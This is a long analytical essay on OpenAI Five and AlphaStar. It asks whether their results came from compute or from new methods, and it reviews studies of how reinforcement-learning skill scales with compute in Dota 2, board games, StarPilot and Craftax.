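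The largest models now train on far more hardware than OpenAI Five did. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the training of GPT-6 Astra as the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest model*. The article also gives the figure as a number of server racks, but each of those racks holds 72 GPUs, so Brockman's version is the plausible one. OpenAI Five used at most 1,536 optimiser GPUs, and each was far slower.

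If each of the 100,000 GPUs sustains one petaflop/s, together they would perform OpenAI Five's ten-month compute budget of 770 petaflop/s-days in about 11 minutes. At a tenth of that speed, they would take less than two hours. Both speeds are assumptions, and both times are derived from them.

The number and speed of the GPUs are not enough to work out the compute used for reinforcement learning, because GPT-6 Astra's training run also included pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. PC Gamer reports that a big share of the compute apparently went into "safety and alignment", but that is not a measure of reinforcement learning either. For illustration, if the run lasted 30 days and reinforcement learning took 1% of it, reinforcement learning would have used 30,000 petaflop/s-days at one petaflop/s per GPU, about 39 times OpenAI Five's total. At a tenth of that speed, it would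 have used 3,000, about four times the total (all derived). Reinforcement learning could therefore have been a very small part of GPT-6 Astra's training and still have used more compute than OpenAI Five.

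## Whether scale alone produced the results

OpenAI was right that it could reach a professional level at Dota 2 without a new learning algorithm, but scale alone did not produce the result. Rerun, a second agent OpenAI trained, beat the final OpenAI Five in more than 98% of games with about a fifth of the training compute, so the code, the settings and the order of training also mattered a great deal. AlphaStar is weaker evidence that existing algorithms are enough, because DeepMind used several new methods and relied heavily on human games.

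### What OpenAI claimed

OpenAI chose Dota 2 because the game seemed beyond existing reinforcement learning methods. Like many researchers, its staff thought games with long delays between actions and results would require something like hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which one part of the system sets goals lasting minutes and another picks individual actions.

In June 2018, when its system was beating amateur teams, OpenAI wrote that it had reached that level "without fundamental advances, contrary to our own expectations". It added that existing algorithms do better than people think, provided they run at sufficient scale and "with a reasonable way of exploring". Its April 2019 post named scale as the fundamental improvement, but also said that achieving and using that scale had taken most of the research effort. OpenAI was therefore not claiming that having enough machines was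 sufficient to produce the results.

The commentator gwern, responding to the June post, called the system "incredibly simple" and listed techniques it did not use, including tree search, a learned model of the game, hierarchical methods and imitation.

In Y Combinator's interview *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros*, either Greg Brockman or Szymon Sidor of OpenAI says that scaling up the team's existing algorithms was usually the fastest way to improve. The Verge's *Brockman talks Dota 2* reports that Brockman testified in 2026, in the court case between Elon Musk and OpenAI, that Jakub Pachocki trained the first Dota bot on 16 CPU cores. Brockman said the team then doubled the cores every week, and the bot became twice as good each time. Twelve doublings would take 16 cores to about 65,000 (derived: 16 × 2<sup>12</sup>), slightly more than the 60,000 that the 1v1 bot used, so his account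 can cover only about three months of growth. "Twice as good" also has no stated measure.

The argument that scale was enough has three premises: the learning algorithm already existed, extra compute caused the improvement, and AlphaStar shows the same thing.

### Did the algorithm already exist?

PPO dates from 2017 and the LSTM from 1997. OpenAI ran both at a new scale without changing how they learn, and they worked despite the long delays between actions and rewards that had worried its staff. In the longest-horizon experiment in the original PPO paper, a reward lost half its weight if it was 0.5 seconds in the future. OpenAI raised this half-life to five minutes, 600 times as long (calculated as 300 ÷ 0.5).

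Berner and colleagues later tested whether the agent could really make use of such distant rewards. They define the horizon as

horizon = 0.133 seconds ÷ (1 − γ)

where γ is the factor by which a reward shrinks for each timestep of delay. They took a skilled agent trained with a horizon of 180 seconds and continued training it with various others. Longer horizons gave higher win rates, up to the longest they tried, 6 to 12 minutes, although the gains diminished. Twelve minutes is 5,400 timesteps (derived: 720 × 7.5). This is the best evidence for OpenAI's claim, because it concerns the very problem that was supposed to require a new algorithm.

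OpenAI did add a lot around PPO, however:

| Addition | What it did | Useful for other tasks? | Evidence that the result depended on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid, the training system | Ran PPO across thousands of machines | Yes; OpenAI also used it for a robotic hand | OpenAI ran all its large-scale training on it |
| Surgery | Kept the agent's skill when the game or network changed | Yes | Rerun did better without it |
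| Hand-designed reward | Gave credit for gold, kills, buildings and so on | Only the general idea | An agent rewarded only for winning learned much more slowly |
| Randomised training games | Varied heroes' health, speed, items and starting level | Yes, with changes | An early 1v1 bot began beating people after OpenAI added it |
| Scripts | Chose items and abilities and controlled the courier | No | OpenAI published no test without them |

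OpenAI Five's reward relied heavily on human judgement. OpenAI's staff wrote it at the start of the project from their knowledge of Dota and changed it little afterwards. Destroying a barracks, an important enemy building, was worth 6 points and winning was worth 5, although OpenAI reduced every reward except the one for winning by 40% for each ten minutes of game time.

To test how much hand-designed rewards mattered, Berner and colleagues trained an agent at small scale on wins and losses alone. It reached a TrueSkill of 155, compared with 105 for the hand-written bot and 254 for the agent that beat OG. An agent could therefore learn to play reasonably well without hand-designed rewards, but nobody has shown that one could reach a professional level without them.

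However, the designed reward did not quite match the goal of winning. While debugging, a team member found that setting 128 of the network's parameters to zero made it win about 55% of games against the unaltered version. Berner and colleagues think training had missed this improvement because the change left the designed reward about the same.

Randomisation helped the agents explore. OpenAI's first agent, in March 2017, beat other bots but got confused against people. It began beating people after OpenAI randomised the units' properties in training. Later, a tester who kept beating the 1v1 bot started to lose once OpenAI increased the randomisation. The agents had also learned early on never to approach Roshan, a powerful monster, and would have kept avoiding it even after they became strong enough to kill it, so OpenAI randomised its health.

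The scripts removed some exploration problems. When OpenAI gave the network control of a new action, the network sometimes quickly learned never to use it, and so never found the few situations where it helped. Scripted purchases avoided this problem for items. Vinyals and colleagues list these scripts, the handcrafted reward and the restricted choice of heroes among the things that made OpenAI's task easier than AlphaStar's.

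Fixing bugs also improved the agent. In June 2018 OpenAI compared the code that had beaten amateur teams with a corrected version. One of the bugs had given heroes a large penalty for reaching level 25.

OpenAI's claim is correct if "algorithm" means the rule that turns experience into new parameters, because none of these additions is such a rule. This is the natural meaning when the alternative is hierarchical reinforcement learning. But anyone predicting how existing code would perform on more machines needs to include everything that affected learning. In that broader sense, OpenAI developed many new methods, some of which apply only to Dota.

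### Did more compute cause the gains?

OpenAI attributed the difference between its defeats in August 2018 and its victory over OG to one major change, "8x more training compute". The version that beat OG also won 99.9% of its games against the August version.

The eightfold increase in compute came from both more play and a larger network. Experience grew only 4.5-fold (derived from 45,000 ÷ 10,000 years), and most of the rest came from the extra arithmetic the larger network needed at each timestep. This is consistent with OpenAI's explanation, because Berner and colleagues treat model size as one of three kinds of scale, along with batch size and training time.

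Other changes had nothing to do with scale. After 26 August OpenAI gave the network new information, such as which areas were affected by a spell and how long temporary effects would last. It also gave the network control over when to "buy back" (pay gold to revive a dead hero immediately), added items, changed training settings and moved to two major new versions of Dota.

The match conditions also differed. At The International, OpenAI Five played with pre-set heroes. Against OG, the two teams took turns choosing heroes, and OpenAI used a program with the network's predicted chance of winning for each of the 4,900,896 possible line-ups. In the first game, OG's first choice raised OpenAI Five's predicted chance of winning from 52.8% to 65.1%. These predictions could be wrong, but they suggest that OpenAI Five had an advantage before play began.

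The 99.9% figure may also exaggerate the improvement. Berner and colleagues warn that when agents from different dates play on the latest version of Dota, the newer agent benefits from having trained on that version. The same bias would affect the 99.9% figure if OpenAI measured it that way.

The agent did improve greatly, though. OpenAI Five lost two of three private games to Team Secret, a professional team, shortly before The International, but between October 2018 and February 2019 it won all ten private games against three other professional teams. These opponents may have been weaker, and the games had restrictions, but the results are free of the bias in comparing old and new agents.

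To measure how much of the improvement came from compute, OpenAI would have had to keep training the August agent with everything else unchanged. It published no such experiment. Its small-scale test of batch size isolated compute and is good evidence that more machines made training faster, but it covered only the early stages.

OpenAI's failure to expand the hero pool further is also hard to interpret. Training had slowed very little when the pool grew from 5 heroes to 18, so after The International OpenAI tried to add more. It spent several weeks training with up to 25 heroes, and the new ones reached about the 95th percentile of human players. They were still improving, but too slowly to reach a professional level before the OG match, so OpenAI played with 17. It suggested three possible causes: too small a network, poor matchmaking for the larger pool, or too little training. More scale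 would fix the network size and the lack of training, but not necessarily the matchmaking. In a later small-scale test, training with 80 heroes was only about 20% slower than with 17, which makes it more plausible that extra training would have worked. However, that test covered only early training, and the failure came at a high level of skill.

### What Rerun shows

OpenAI trained Rerun from scratch on the final code and game version, and changed only four settings during the run:

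- It raised the share of each hero's reward that came from the team's average from 0.3 to 0.8.
- It lengthened the horizon from 180 to 360 seconds.
- It reduced the bonus for varied actions to a tenth of its starting value.
- It reduced the learning rate to a tenth of its starting value.

Rerun reached a higher level than OpenAI Five with a much simpler schedule, which shows that the method works from scratch. Without that result, OpenAI Five's skill might have seemed to depend on a lucky combination of the surgeries, abandoned stretches and improvised adjustments in its ten months of training. In the days before The International, for instance, OpenAI's staff repeatedly changed the learning rate by hand.

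Rerun also shows that compute alone does not determine skill. It had the same kind of network and the same learning algorithm as the final OpenAI Five, yet OpenAI Five lost nearly every game to it despite using about five times the compute. Based on its ratings, Rerun passed the level of the agent that beat OG between iterations 43,000 and 54,000, after 115 to 145 petaflop/s-days. OpenAI Five had needed 5.3 to 6.7 times as much compute to reach that level (derived: 770 ÷ 145 and 770 ÷ 115).

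Rerun also used only about 1.6 times as much compute as the agent that lost at The International in August (derived: 150 ÷ 96). That agent lost 99.9% of its games to the version that beat OG, and Rerun won over 98% against a slightly later version. Even allowing for the August agent's unfamiliarity with the new rules, a 1.6-fold increase in compute is very unlikely to explain such a difference. Most of the difference must have come from the larger network and the improvements to the code and settings.

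Surgery itself may be part of the reason OpenAI Five was weaker than Rerun. Berner and colleagues report that the run with surgery levelled off at a lower skill, and they name this as a problem for future work. The order in which an agent meets new things can also matter. When OpenAI tried to reproduce the result with all the final items available, the agents' rewards and TrueSkill fell as they started to use the Divine Rapier. A hero who dies drops this item, and an enemy can pick it up. When OpenAI banned it and repeated the experiment, TrueSkill kept rising.

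The original run did not have this problem. OpenAI had added the Rapier to that run only after making the heroes share their rewards completely, and Berner and colleagues suspect that this order prevented the problem. If they are right, two runs with the same algorithm, items and compute could reach different skill levels depending on when a single item was added.

Rerun is limited evidence because it was one run and OpenAI rated it against its own agents, mostly earlier versions of OpenAI Five. Rerun's 98% win rate may therefore partly reflect weaknesses that those agents shared. It also does not show that compute was unimportant, since Rerun still trained on a large scale for two months and depended on lessons from a much larger run.

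### Does AlphaStar show the same thing?

Vinyals and colleagues at DeepMind describe AlphaStar as a combination of new and existing techniques, and call its use of human data "critical". They do not claim that scale was enough. They tested the techniques with ablations, experiments that add or remove one component at a time. The ablations used a simplified version of the problem, with one map and only Protoss against Protoss, and limited reinforcement learning to 10<sup>10</sup> steps. The first agent in this table learned by reinforcement learning alone and the second by imitation alone. Each later row adds to the one above it.

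| Training method | Elo | Win rate against the agent in the row above (derived) |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 | — |
| Imitation of human games only | 936 | 98% |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the imitation network | 1,020 | 58% |
| Adding a penalty for departing from the imitation network | 1,400 | 83% |
| Adding strategies sampled from human games | 1,540 | 64% |
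| Adding main exploiters to the league | 1,693 | 65% |
| Adding league exploiters | 1,824 | 63% |

Without human data, the agent was worse than the game's built-in "Very Easy" bot, which had an Elo rating of 418. Based on the Elo formula, the agent would have won about 25% of games against that bot.

Starting from a network that imitates people was not enough either. Reinforcement learning improved that network by only 84 points until DeepMind added the penalty for departing from it, which added another 380 points (both figures are derived). Human games therefore seem to have helped mainly by keeping the agent's play sensible while it searched for improvements.

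Vinyals and colleagues explain why random exploration does badly in StarCraft II. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units will usually do worse when it first tries air units, because it doesn't yet know how to use them. To discover that they are useful, it would have to build and control them well over thousands of steps. As an illustration, suppose that a strategy requires ten unusual choices in a row and the agent makes each with a probability of 10%. Its chance of finding the strategy in one attempt is 0.1<sup>10</sup>, or one in 10<sup>10</sup>, and ten times as much play would let it find strategies with only one more such choice. If exploration in StarCraft II is like this, no realistic increase in compute could replace the human games.

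The Elo scores understate the exploiters' effect on the league. DeepMind measured how well one whole population of agents does against another when each side plays its best mixture of strategies. This score rose from 6% with main agents only to 35% with main exploiters added and 62% with league exploiters as well. Plain self-play scored 1,519 Elo, almost as much as the 1,540 for self-play combined with games against past players, but its agents forgot more. Against whichever past version beat them most often, they won 46% of games on average, compared with about 70% for the combination.

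Some of the largest effects came from changes to the learning method. During training, AlphaStar's estimate of future reward used what both the player and the opponent could see. This raised the win rate against a fixed set of opponents from 22% to 82%. In a similar test, an agent trained with V-trace alone won 49% of games, and adding uncorrected reward estimates and UPGO raised this to 82%. OpenAI reached its result without giving the reward estimate hidden information, which was one of AlphaStar's most useful techniques. Berner and colleagues thought it was worth trying in Dota 2.

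The network's design mattered too. Before any reinforcement learning, DeepMind's additions to a basic network raised its win rate against the built-in Elite bot from below 10% to 87%.

### What a test at fixed experience can show

The ablations compare methods after the same amount of experience, about 5% of what each agent in the final league received. They show which methods learn fastest at that budget, but not which would be best after 20 times as much training, because a method that learns slowly at first may catch up.

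OpenAI's experience shows that a short run can be misleading. At Rerun's pace, 10<sup>10</sup> timesteps take about six hours of training, or 16 hours if runs are matched by game time instead of steps (derived: 10<sup>10</sup> ÷ 983,040 × 2.1 seconds, then × 0.37 ÷ 0.133 for game time). According to OpenAI's June 2018 post, its agents took several hours to learn basic ideas such as gathering gold, and several days to use simple human strategies consistently. If OpenAI had stopped after six hours, it too might have concluded that learning from scratch did not work.

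Human data could have mattered less in StarCraft II with a larger training budget. In Go, AlphaGo began by imitating people, but AlphaGo Zero learned without human games and became stronger. Other components may matter more as training continues. The league, for example, could have helped more in the full 44-day run than in the shorter ablations, because an agent has more past opponents to forget in a longer run. DeepMind did not publish a full-length run without human data or without the league, so the size of either effect at AlphaStar's scale is unknown.

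More training with the full method improved AlphaStar's results. AlphaStar Mid was in the top 0.5% of human players after 27 days, and AlphaStar Final was on average in the top 0.15% after 44 days. Both started from an imitation network in the top 16%. These results support the view that more compute improves a method that already works, but they provide little evidence about whether compute can replace the human games.

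### The best case for each reading

The best argument for scale is that PPO worked on a game this long, although OpenAI's staff had expected it to fail. Several of the additions also mattered less than they seemed to. OpenAI penalised heroes for leaving randomly assigned parts of the map, to stop all five from staying together, but a later test found little benefit. An agent rewarded only for winning still learned to beat the hand-written bot. On this view, human guidance mostly saved time and could not have produced a professional-level agent without enough compute.

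The strongest argument that methods mattered is that the skill OpenAI got from a given amount of compute depended heavily on how it used that compute. Rerun became more skilled with 150 petaflop/s-days of compute than OpenAI Five did with 820. OpenAI's researchers had to find the better code and settings that Rerun used, and they had to build Rapid before they could use thousands of machines. AlphaStar depended even more on new methods, at least with the amount of compute DeepMind tested.

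These two cases are compatible, because human knowledge and compute can partly replace each other. Tencent, for example, found that its smaller version of AlphaStar needed more human guidance to work. The evidence supports a modest version of OpenAI's claim, that PPO was good enough for Dota 2 and that a professional-level agent needed far more compute than researchers usually used. It does not support the stronger claim that compute alone mattered, or that any reasonable method would have worked with enough compute.

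Berner and colleagues suggested that their methods could solve any continuous, zero-sum game between two teams, provided that hundreds of thousands of copies of the game can run in parallel. Few problems outside games meet that condition.

### Chollet's objection

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, makes a different criticism. He accepts that scale can produce skill but denies that the skill is evidence of intelligence. He argues that with unlimited training data or built-in knowledge, developers can reach any level of skill at a given task. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it already knew and how much experience it had.

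People who play chess well must have learned it using general abilities, so their skill is a sign of those abilities, but a program may have reached the same skill in a way that is useless for anything else. In an interview with The Verge (2019), Chollet said that using Dota or StarCraft to measure general intelligence repeats the mistake researchers made with chess, where their work produced good chess programs and little else.

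By this standard, OpenAI Five's 45,000 years of play, designed reward and scripts all count against it. Chollet allows that skill at a task is a good measure if the task itself is the goal, but OpenAI wanted more than a Dota player. It hoped that systems able to solve complex video games would be highly general, and said it would ultimately judge the project by its use in real-world tasks. OpenAI reused the training system for its robotic hand, but the system had to learn the new task from the beginning, so the reuse is evidence of a general learning method but not of a general agent.

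Some versions of this criticism go too far. Players won only 42 of 7,257 games against OpenAI Five in four days of public play. Some people could beat it after a few days of practice, but *Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'* (2022), a summary of Chollet's paper, makes this claim about people in general. Berner and colleagues found that the agent usually played well enough after a game update to adapt smoothly with more training, although The Next Web (2020) wrote that the slightest change to the rules would cause a sudden drop in performance. OpenAI moved to a new version of the game just eight days before the OG match. But the agent's skill fell significantly when OpenAI suddenly gave the network control of buying back, so OpenAI introduced that change gradually.

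AlphaStar's test on the public server shows a similar dependence on training. The game's publisher changed the set of maps a few weeks before the test, and instead of retraining AlphaStar, DeepMind had it play only on the four maps it had already trained on.

OpenAI Five could play on a team with people even though it had trained only with copies of itself. OpenAI had expected this to require separate training. The ability is real generalisation, although OpenAI Five had already practised with the same game, rules and heroes for thousands of years of game time.

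## Whether performance rises predictably with compute

OpenAI Five improved for most of its training, but OpenAI published no forecast of how strong it would become. The best evidence that researchers can make such forecasts comes from later, much smaller experiments. In the most careful one, published in October 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind forecast the skill of agents trained with 100 times as much compute as the runs used to make the forecast. Their forecasts were off by about 11 percentage points of win rate.

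### Three claims about predictability

People who say that performance rises predictably with compute may mean any of three things:

1. Skill keeps rising as compute increases.
2. Skill follows a smooth curve as compute increases.
3. A curve fitted to small runs forecasts the skill of larger runs before anyone trains them.

Ratings from one long run can support the first claim. The second requires the same game and training method throughout, and preferably several runs. The third requires choosing a curve before training the larger system, because different formulas can closely fit the existing results and then diverge at larger scales.

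### OpenAI Five's TrueSkill curve

Berner and colleagues plot OpenAI Five's TrueSkill rating against its training compute. The rating climbed quickly to 200 early in training, then more slowly to 254 by the match against OG. Each rating is based on 750 games against reference agents of similar strength, so chance had little effect on it.

The curve supports the first claim, at least up to 770 petaflop/s-days. After the match, OpenAI wrote that it had reached this level "without hitting any fundamental performance limits", but its later paper reports that the original run levelled off below Rerun, the second agent. The limit therefore seems to have come from that run rather than the method. Berner and colleagues expected Rerun to keep improving, because its rating was still rising and they had not finished adjusting its learning rate and horizon, but they stopped it without testing this.

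The second claim is harder to judge because OpenAI kept changing the game while it trained the agent. The curve bends near 600 petaflop/s-days, around the time OpenAI gave the network control over buying back dead heroes and moved to a major new version of Dota. All the ratings come from games under the final rules, which favours newer agents. Berner and colleagues think this contributed to the bend.

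Runs with identical settings seem to be repeatable. OpenAI's four small baseline runs differed by about 2 TrueSkill points, equivalent to a 58% win rate (calculated from a normal distribution in which an 8.3-point gap means 80%). But those runs covered only early training, and OpenAI trained the full-scale agent once. Rerun reached the same rating with about a fifth of the compute, so the curve for PPO on Dota 2 depends on the code, settings and game version.

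Neither OpenAI Five nor AlphaStar tests whether performance rises predictably with compute. OpenAI did not publish a predicted performance curve in advance, and DeepMind reported AlphaStar's public-server results at only two points in the final league's training.

### What people could foresee in 2018

In June 2018, after OpenAI announced that its system was beating amateur teams, Alex Irpan, a machine-learning researcher outside the company, forecast its progress. He saw no sign of a plateau and expected skill to keep rising with more training, though perhaps more slowly. He gave OpenAI about a 50% chance of beating a professional team at The International in August.

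Irpan was unsure about the timing. OpenAI's plots suggested training times of 7 to 19 days, and 60 days remained. He thought the main obstacle would be the engineering needed to remove restrictions on the game, after which OpenAI might have to train a new agent from scratch. He said the odds would improve if OpenAI could continue training an existing agent, which surgery later made possible.

OpenAI Five lost both games in August and beat the world champions the following April. Irpan was right about the direction, and a 50% forecast is compatible with either result. Berner and colleagues at OpenAI recall thinking in the days before the event that the agent was probably not yet as good as the best human players.

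Forecasting a match is difficult because small differences in rating have a large effect on the win rate. The 8.3 points that give an 80% win rate are only 3% of the distance from random play to the agent that beat OG (derived from 8.3 ÷ 254). A forecaster would also need to know the human team's rating on the same scale. In *openai finals* (2019), written after the OG match, Irpan argued that going from semi-professional to professional level is mostly a matter of more training time and steady improvement. His argument supports the first claim but gives no estimate of the time needed.

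OpenAI made one extrapolation in advance, that it could add heroes with little slowdown. This proved wrong when its 25-hero attempt did not reach professional level.

After a later small-scale test with 80 heroes, Berner and colleagues made another such forecast, suggesting that an 80-hero agent with Rerun's resources would need about 20% more training to reach a similar level. But the measured training speed was 0.8 times that of the 17-hero agents, which implies 25% more (derived: 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25).

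The test covered only early training, and its agents learned all their heroes together from the beginning. In the 25-hero attempt, OpenAI added new heroes when the network already played the old ones very well. OpenAI compared this to a person learning a new hero when everyone else has mastered theirs.

### Smooth curves in board games

Board games allow a cleaner test because the rules stay fixed and training takes little enough compute to repeat. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 networks of various sizes to play Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The boards ranged from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, sizes at which an existing program can play perfectly.

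For each board, Jones found the best Elo rating that any network reached with a given amount of compute. The resulting curve is flat at first, while the agents play no better than chance. It then climbs by about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in compute and flattens at perfect play.

Jones used the standard Elo formula, which differs slightly from DeepMind's:

chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 10<sup>−gap ÷ 400</sup>)

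An agent with twice its opponent's compute leads by about 150 points and wins 70% of games (derived: 500 × log<sub>10</sub> 2 = 150). Jones rounds the win rate to two-thirds.

The pattern also held across board sizes. Curves fitted to smaller boards accurately predicted the curves for larger ones, and the error shrank quickly as Jones included more small boards. These predictions covered a very wide range of compute. The compute needed for perfect play rose sevenfold with each step in board size, so a 9 × 9 board needed about 118,000 times as much as a 3 × 3 board (derived: 7<sup>6</sup>). Jones warned that this regularity might depend on Hex's simple rules.

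Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found similar curves in Connect Four and Pentago, in which players try to form a line of tokens. They repeated each training run six times. When one agent has more compute than another and both use the best network size for their budget, the odds of winning follow a power law:

odds of winning = (compute of the first agent ÷ compute of the second)<sup>α</sup>

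The exponent α, which relates strength to compute, was 0.55 in both Connect Four and Pentago, so an agent with twice its opponent's compute wins 59% of games (derived: 2<sup>0.55</sup> ÷ (1 + 2<sup>0.55</sup>)). When compute was plentiful, strength rose with network size to the power 0.88 in Connect Four and 0.87 in Pentago. The best network size rose with compute to the power 0.62 in Connect Four and 0.63 in Pentago.

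Jones's results for Hex correspond to a much higher exponent, about 1.3, and Neumann and Gros could not explain the difference. A smooth curve in one game therefore can't be used to predict how steep the curve will be in another. Neumann and Gros were also cautious about extending their results to AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, because Go and chess are much bigger games and DeepMind used a different type of network. If the same rule did apply, DeepMind could have trained better players in the same time by making those networks up to 100 times as large.

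Two years later, the same researchers found that this pattern did not hold in every game. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), Neumann and Gros report that larger networks played Checkers and Oware better up to a certain size and worse beyond it. The agents had not simply reached perfect play, since Oware agents trained with different settings achieved higher ratings.

Neumann and Gros trace the reversal to the positions the agents see most often. In Connect Four, individual positions become rarer as the game goes on. In Checkers and Oware, many games converge on a small set of endings, which therefore appear very often in training. The larger networks became more accurate on these endings but less accurate on early positions, which matter more for winning. A curve fitted to the smaller networks would not have predicted the reversal.

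### Measuring skill by compute

Many games have no natural rating like Elo, and the average score can be a poor substitute. StarPilot, a side-scrolling shooter, gives one point for each enemy destroyed and ten for finishing the level. An agent has to learn to aim and dodge to average 5 or 10 points, but then needs little more skill to average 15 or 20. Its score can therefore jump even if its ability improves steadily.

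Hilton and colleagues dealt with this by measuring skill in units of compute. They define an agent's intrinsic performance as the minimum compute needed to train a network of any size in the same family to the same average score. If reaching an average of 15 points takes at least 10<sup>15</sup> operations, every agent that averages 15 points has an intrinsic performance of 10<sup>15</sup>, however much compute its own training used.

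Their results fit the formula

*I*<sup>−β</sup> = (*N*<sub>0</sub> ÷ *N*)<sup>*a*</sup> + (*E*<sub>0</sub> ÷ *E*)<sup>*b*</sup>

where *I* is intrinsic performance, *N* is the number of parameters, *E* is the number of timesteps played, and the other symbols are constants fitted to each game. The first term is the handicap from a small network, and the second is the handicap from too little play. Balancing the two gives the best network size for a budget, which grows as compute to the power *b* ÷ (*a* + *b*).

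Researchers can use intrinsic performance to predict how to divide a compute budget between network size and play, but not to predict the score that a larger budget will achieve. For the most efficient agents, intrinsic performance equals compute by definition, so plotting one against the other always gives a straight line. Hilton and colleagues say that extrapolating to unseen levels of skill requires a natural measure such as a rating.

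Researchers found a power law relating the best network size to compute in the one-against-one version of Dota 2. They used PPO to train networks with LSTMs from 8 to 4,096 units wide for 13.6 to 82.6 billion timesteps. They tuned the learning rate for each size but trained each network only once. The best network size grew as compute to the power of about 0.76, so with ten times the compute, the best network was about 5.8 times as large and trained for about 1.7 times as many timesteps (derived from 10<sup>0.76</sup> and 10 ÷ 5.8).

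TrueSkill also rose smoothly over most of the range, and each additional point took about 55% more compute. At high skill levels, the ratings departed from this trend. Hilton and colleagues suspected that their networks were approaching a maximum TrueSkill, so they tried two formulas that include a maximum. The first gave a maximum of 35 and the second gave 54. At 55% more compute per point, going from the lower figure to the higher would take about 3,000 times as much compute (derived: 1.546<sup>18.6</sup>). They had too little data at high skill to choose between the formulas, so they could not forecast how good a one-against-one bot would eventually become.

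The exponent of 0.76 is uncertain too. Hilton and colleagues measured values of 0.40 to 0.65 in three simple video games and 0.66 to 0.80 in a digit-recognition task. They mention a conjecture that careful measurement would give about 0.5 everywhere, but consider their results inconclusive.

At OpenAI Five's scale, two plausible exponents give best network sizes nearly ten times apart. The largest network for which the paper determines a best compute budget had 2.1 million parameters, and that budget was only about 0.035 petaflop/s-days (derived from the paper's formula). Rerun used about 200 petaflop/s-days, counting the compute for choosing actions as the paper does. Extending the trend to Rerun gives a best size of 1.5 billion parameters with an exponent of 0.76, or 160 million with an exponent of 0.5 (both derived). OpenAI's network had 158.5 million parameters, but the close match with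 the second figure is probably luck, since Rerun controlled five heroes in a more complicated game.

Hilton and colleagues also used the digit-recognition task to study long delays between actions and rewards, lengthening the horizon from 1 step to 256. The data needed to reach 99% accuracy rose roughly linearly with the horizon. This suggests that researchers could predict how much more data a longer task would need, but the agent in this experiment had nothing to explore. OpenAI Five also had a much longer horizon of 180 seconds, or 1,350 timesteps (derived: 180 × 7.5).

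### A forecast tested at 100 times the compute

Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) set out to test forecasts directly in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*. They trained agents on StarPilot and Craftax using A2C, an actor-critic algorithm closely related to PPO. In Craftax, an agent explores and fights through a series of levels. Both games generate their levels at random, so agents can't memorise them.

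The work had three stages:

1. At budgets from 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> operations, they tried combinations of seven batch sizes, seven learning rates and four network sizes. They fitted formulas for the best batch size and learning rate at each budget.
2. Using those settings, they trained networks of many sizes at budgets from 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> operations, with ten runs of each. They fitted one formula for the best network size and another for the best Elo rating.
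3. They used the formulas to forecast results at 10<sup>18</sup> and 10<sup>19</sup> operations, then trained agents at those budgets.

StarPilot and Craftax are single-player games, so Zheng and colleagues compared agents by their scores on the same 1,024 held-out levels. For each pair of agents, the one with the higher score on a level counted as the winner. The researchers calculated Elo ratings from these results, with random play set at zero.

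| Game | Compute (operations) | Forecast Elo | Actual Elo | Error in win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 10<sup>18</sup> | 1,151.5 | 1,110.7 | +5.8 points |
| Craftax | 10<sup>18</sup> | 2,043.0 | 2,087.5 | −6.4 points |
| StarPilot | 10<sup>19</sup> | 1,392.5 | 1,312.3 | +11.3 points |
| Craftax | 10<sup>19</sup> | 2,266.8 | 2,185.9 | +11.4 points |

An error of 11 points means that an agent as good as the forecast would have beaten the actual agent in 61% of contests instead of 50%. The agents trained with 10<sup>19</sup> operations performed as well as the formula predicted for a little under half that compute (derived: 10<sup>80.2 ÷ 241</sup> = 2.2 and 10<sup>80.9 ÷ 224</sup> = 2.3). This is a good forecast for a hundredfold extrapolation. The Craftax agent scored 54.0%, compared with 20.6% for the best previously published result, but it used 135 billion frames of play and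 the earlier result used 4 billion.

However, both forecasts for 10<sup>19</sup> operations were too high, and the Craftax result suggests that the curve may be flattening. In Craftax, with the recommended network size, the last tenfold increase in compute added 123 Elo points (derived: 2,185.9 − 2,062.8), but the formula had predicted 224. In StarPilot, it added 210 of the predicted 241. Zheng and colleagues tried only one configuration at the largest budget, so better settings might have brought the results closer to the forecasts.

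The average score was much harder to predict than Elo. In StarPilot, a similar formula for the score fitted the small runs well but extrapolated poorly. In Craftax, it did not even fit the small runs. The success of the Elo forecasts therefore depended on the choice of measure. But Elo compares agents only with one another, so a reader cannot tell from a forecast of 1,392 how many enemies the agent will destroy or whether it will finish a level.

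The benefit of extra compute can be compared across these studies by converting each Elo slope into the win rate against an agent with half the compute:

| Game | Study | Elo points per tenfold compute | Win rate with twice the compute (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | Jones | 500 | 70% |
| Connect Four and Pentago | Neumann and Gros | 220 (derived: 0.55 × 400) | 59% |
| StarPilot | Zheng and colleagues | 241 | 60% |
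| Craftax | Zheng and colleagues | 224 | 60% |

The agent that beat OG used eight times as much compute as the August 2018 version and won 99.9% of games against it. If compute were the only reason, an agent would win 91% of games against one trained with half as much (derived: eight times is three doublings, and 999<sup>1/3</sup> ≈ 10, or odds of ten to one). That is a far larger gain per doubling than in any of these controlled studies. Dota 2 may reward extra training more, but the changes to the code and game version are a more likely explanation for much of the difference.

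OpenAI Five used over 6,000 times as much compute as the largest runs by Zheng and colleagues (derived: 6.65 × 10<sup>22</sup> ÷ 10<sup>19</sup>). Their results make it more plausible that OpenAI could have forecast its agent's progress under fixed rules, but a forecast from their scale to OpenAI Five's would have to extend much further than the hundredfold range they tested.

### Predicting the best settings

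Predicting the best settings for a large run may be useful even if the agent's final skill is uncertain. Zheng and colleagues found that the best batch size grew in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.39 in StarPilot and 0.26 in Craftax. With eight times the compute, the best batch would therefore be 2.3 times as large in StarPilot and 1.7 times as large in Craftax (derived: 8<sup>0.39</sup> and 8<sup>0.26</sup>). The best learning rate changed little.

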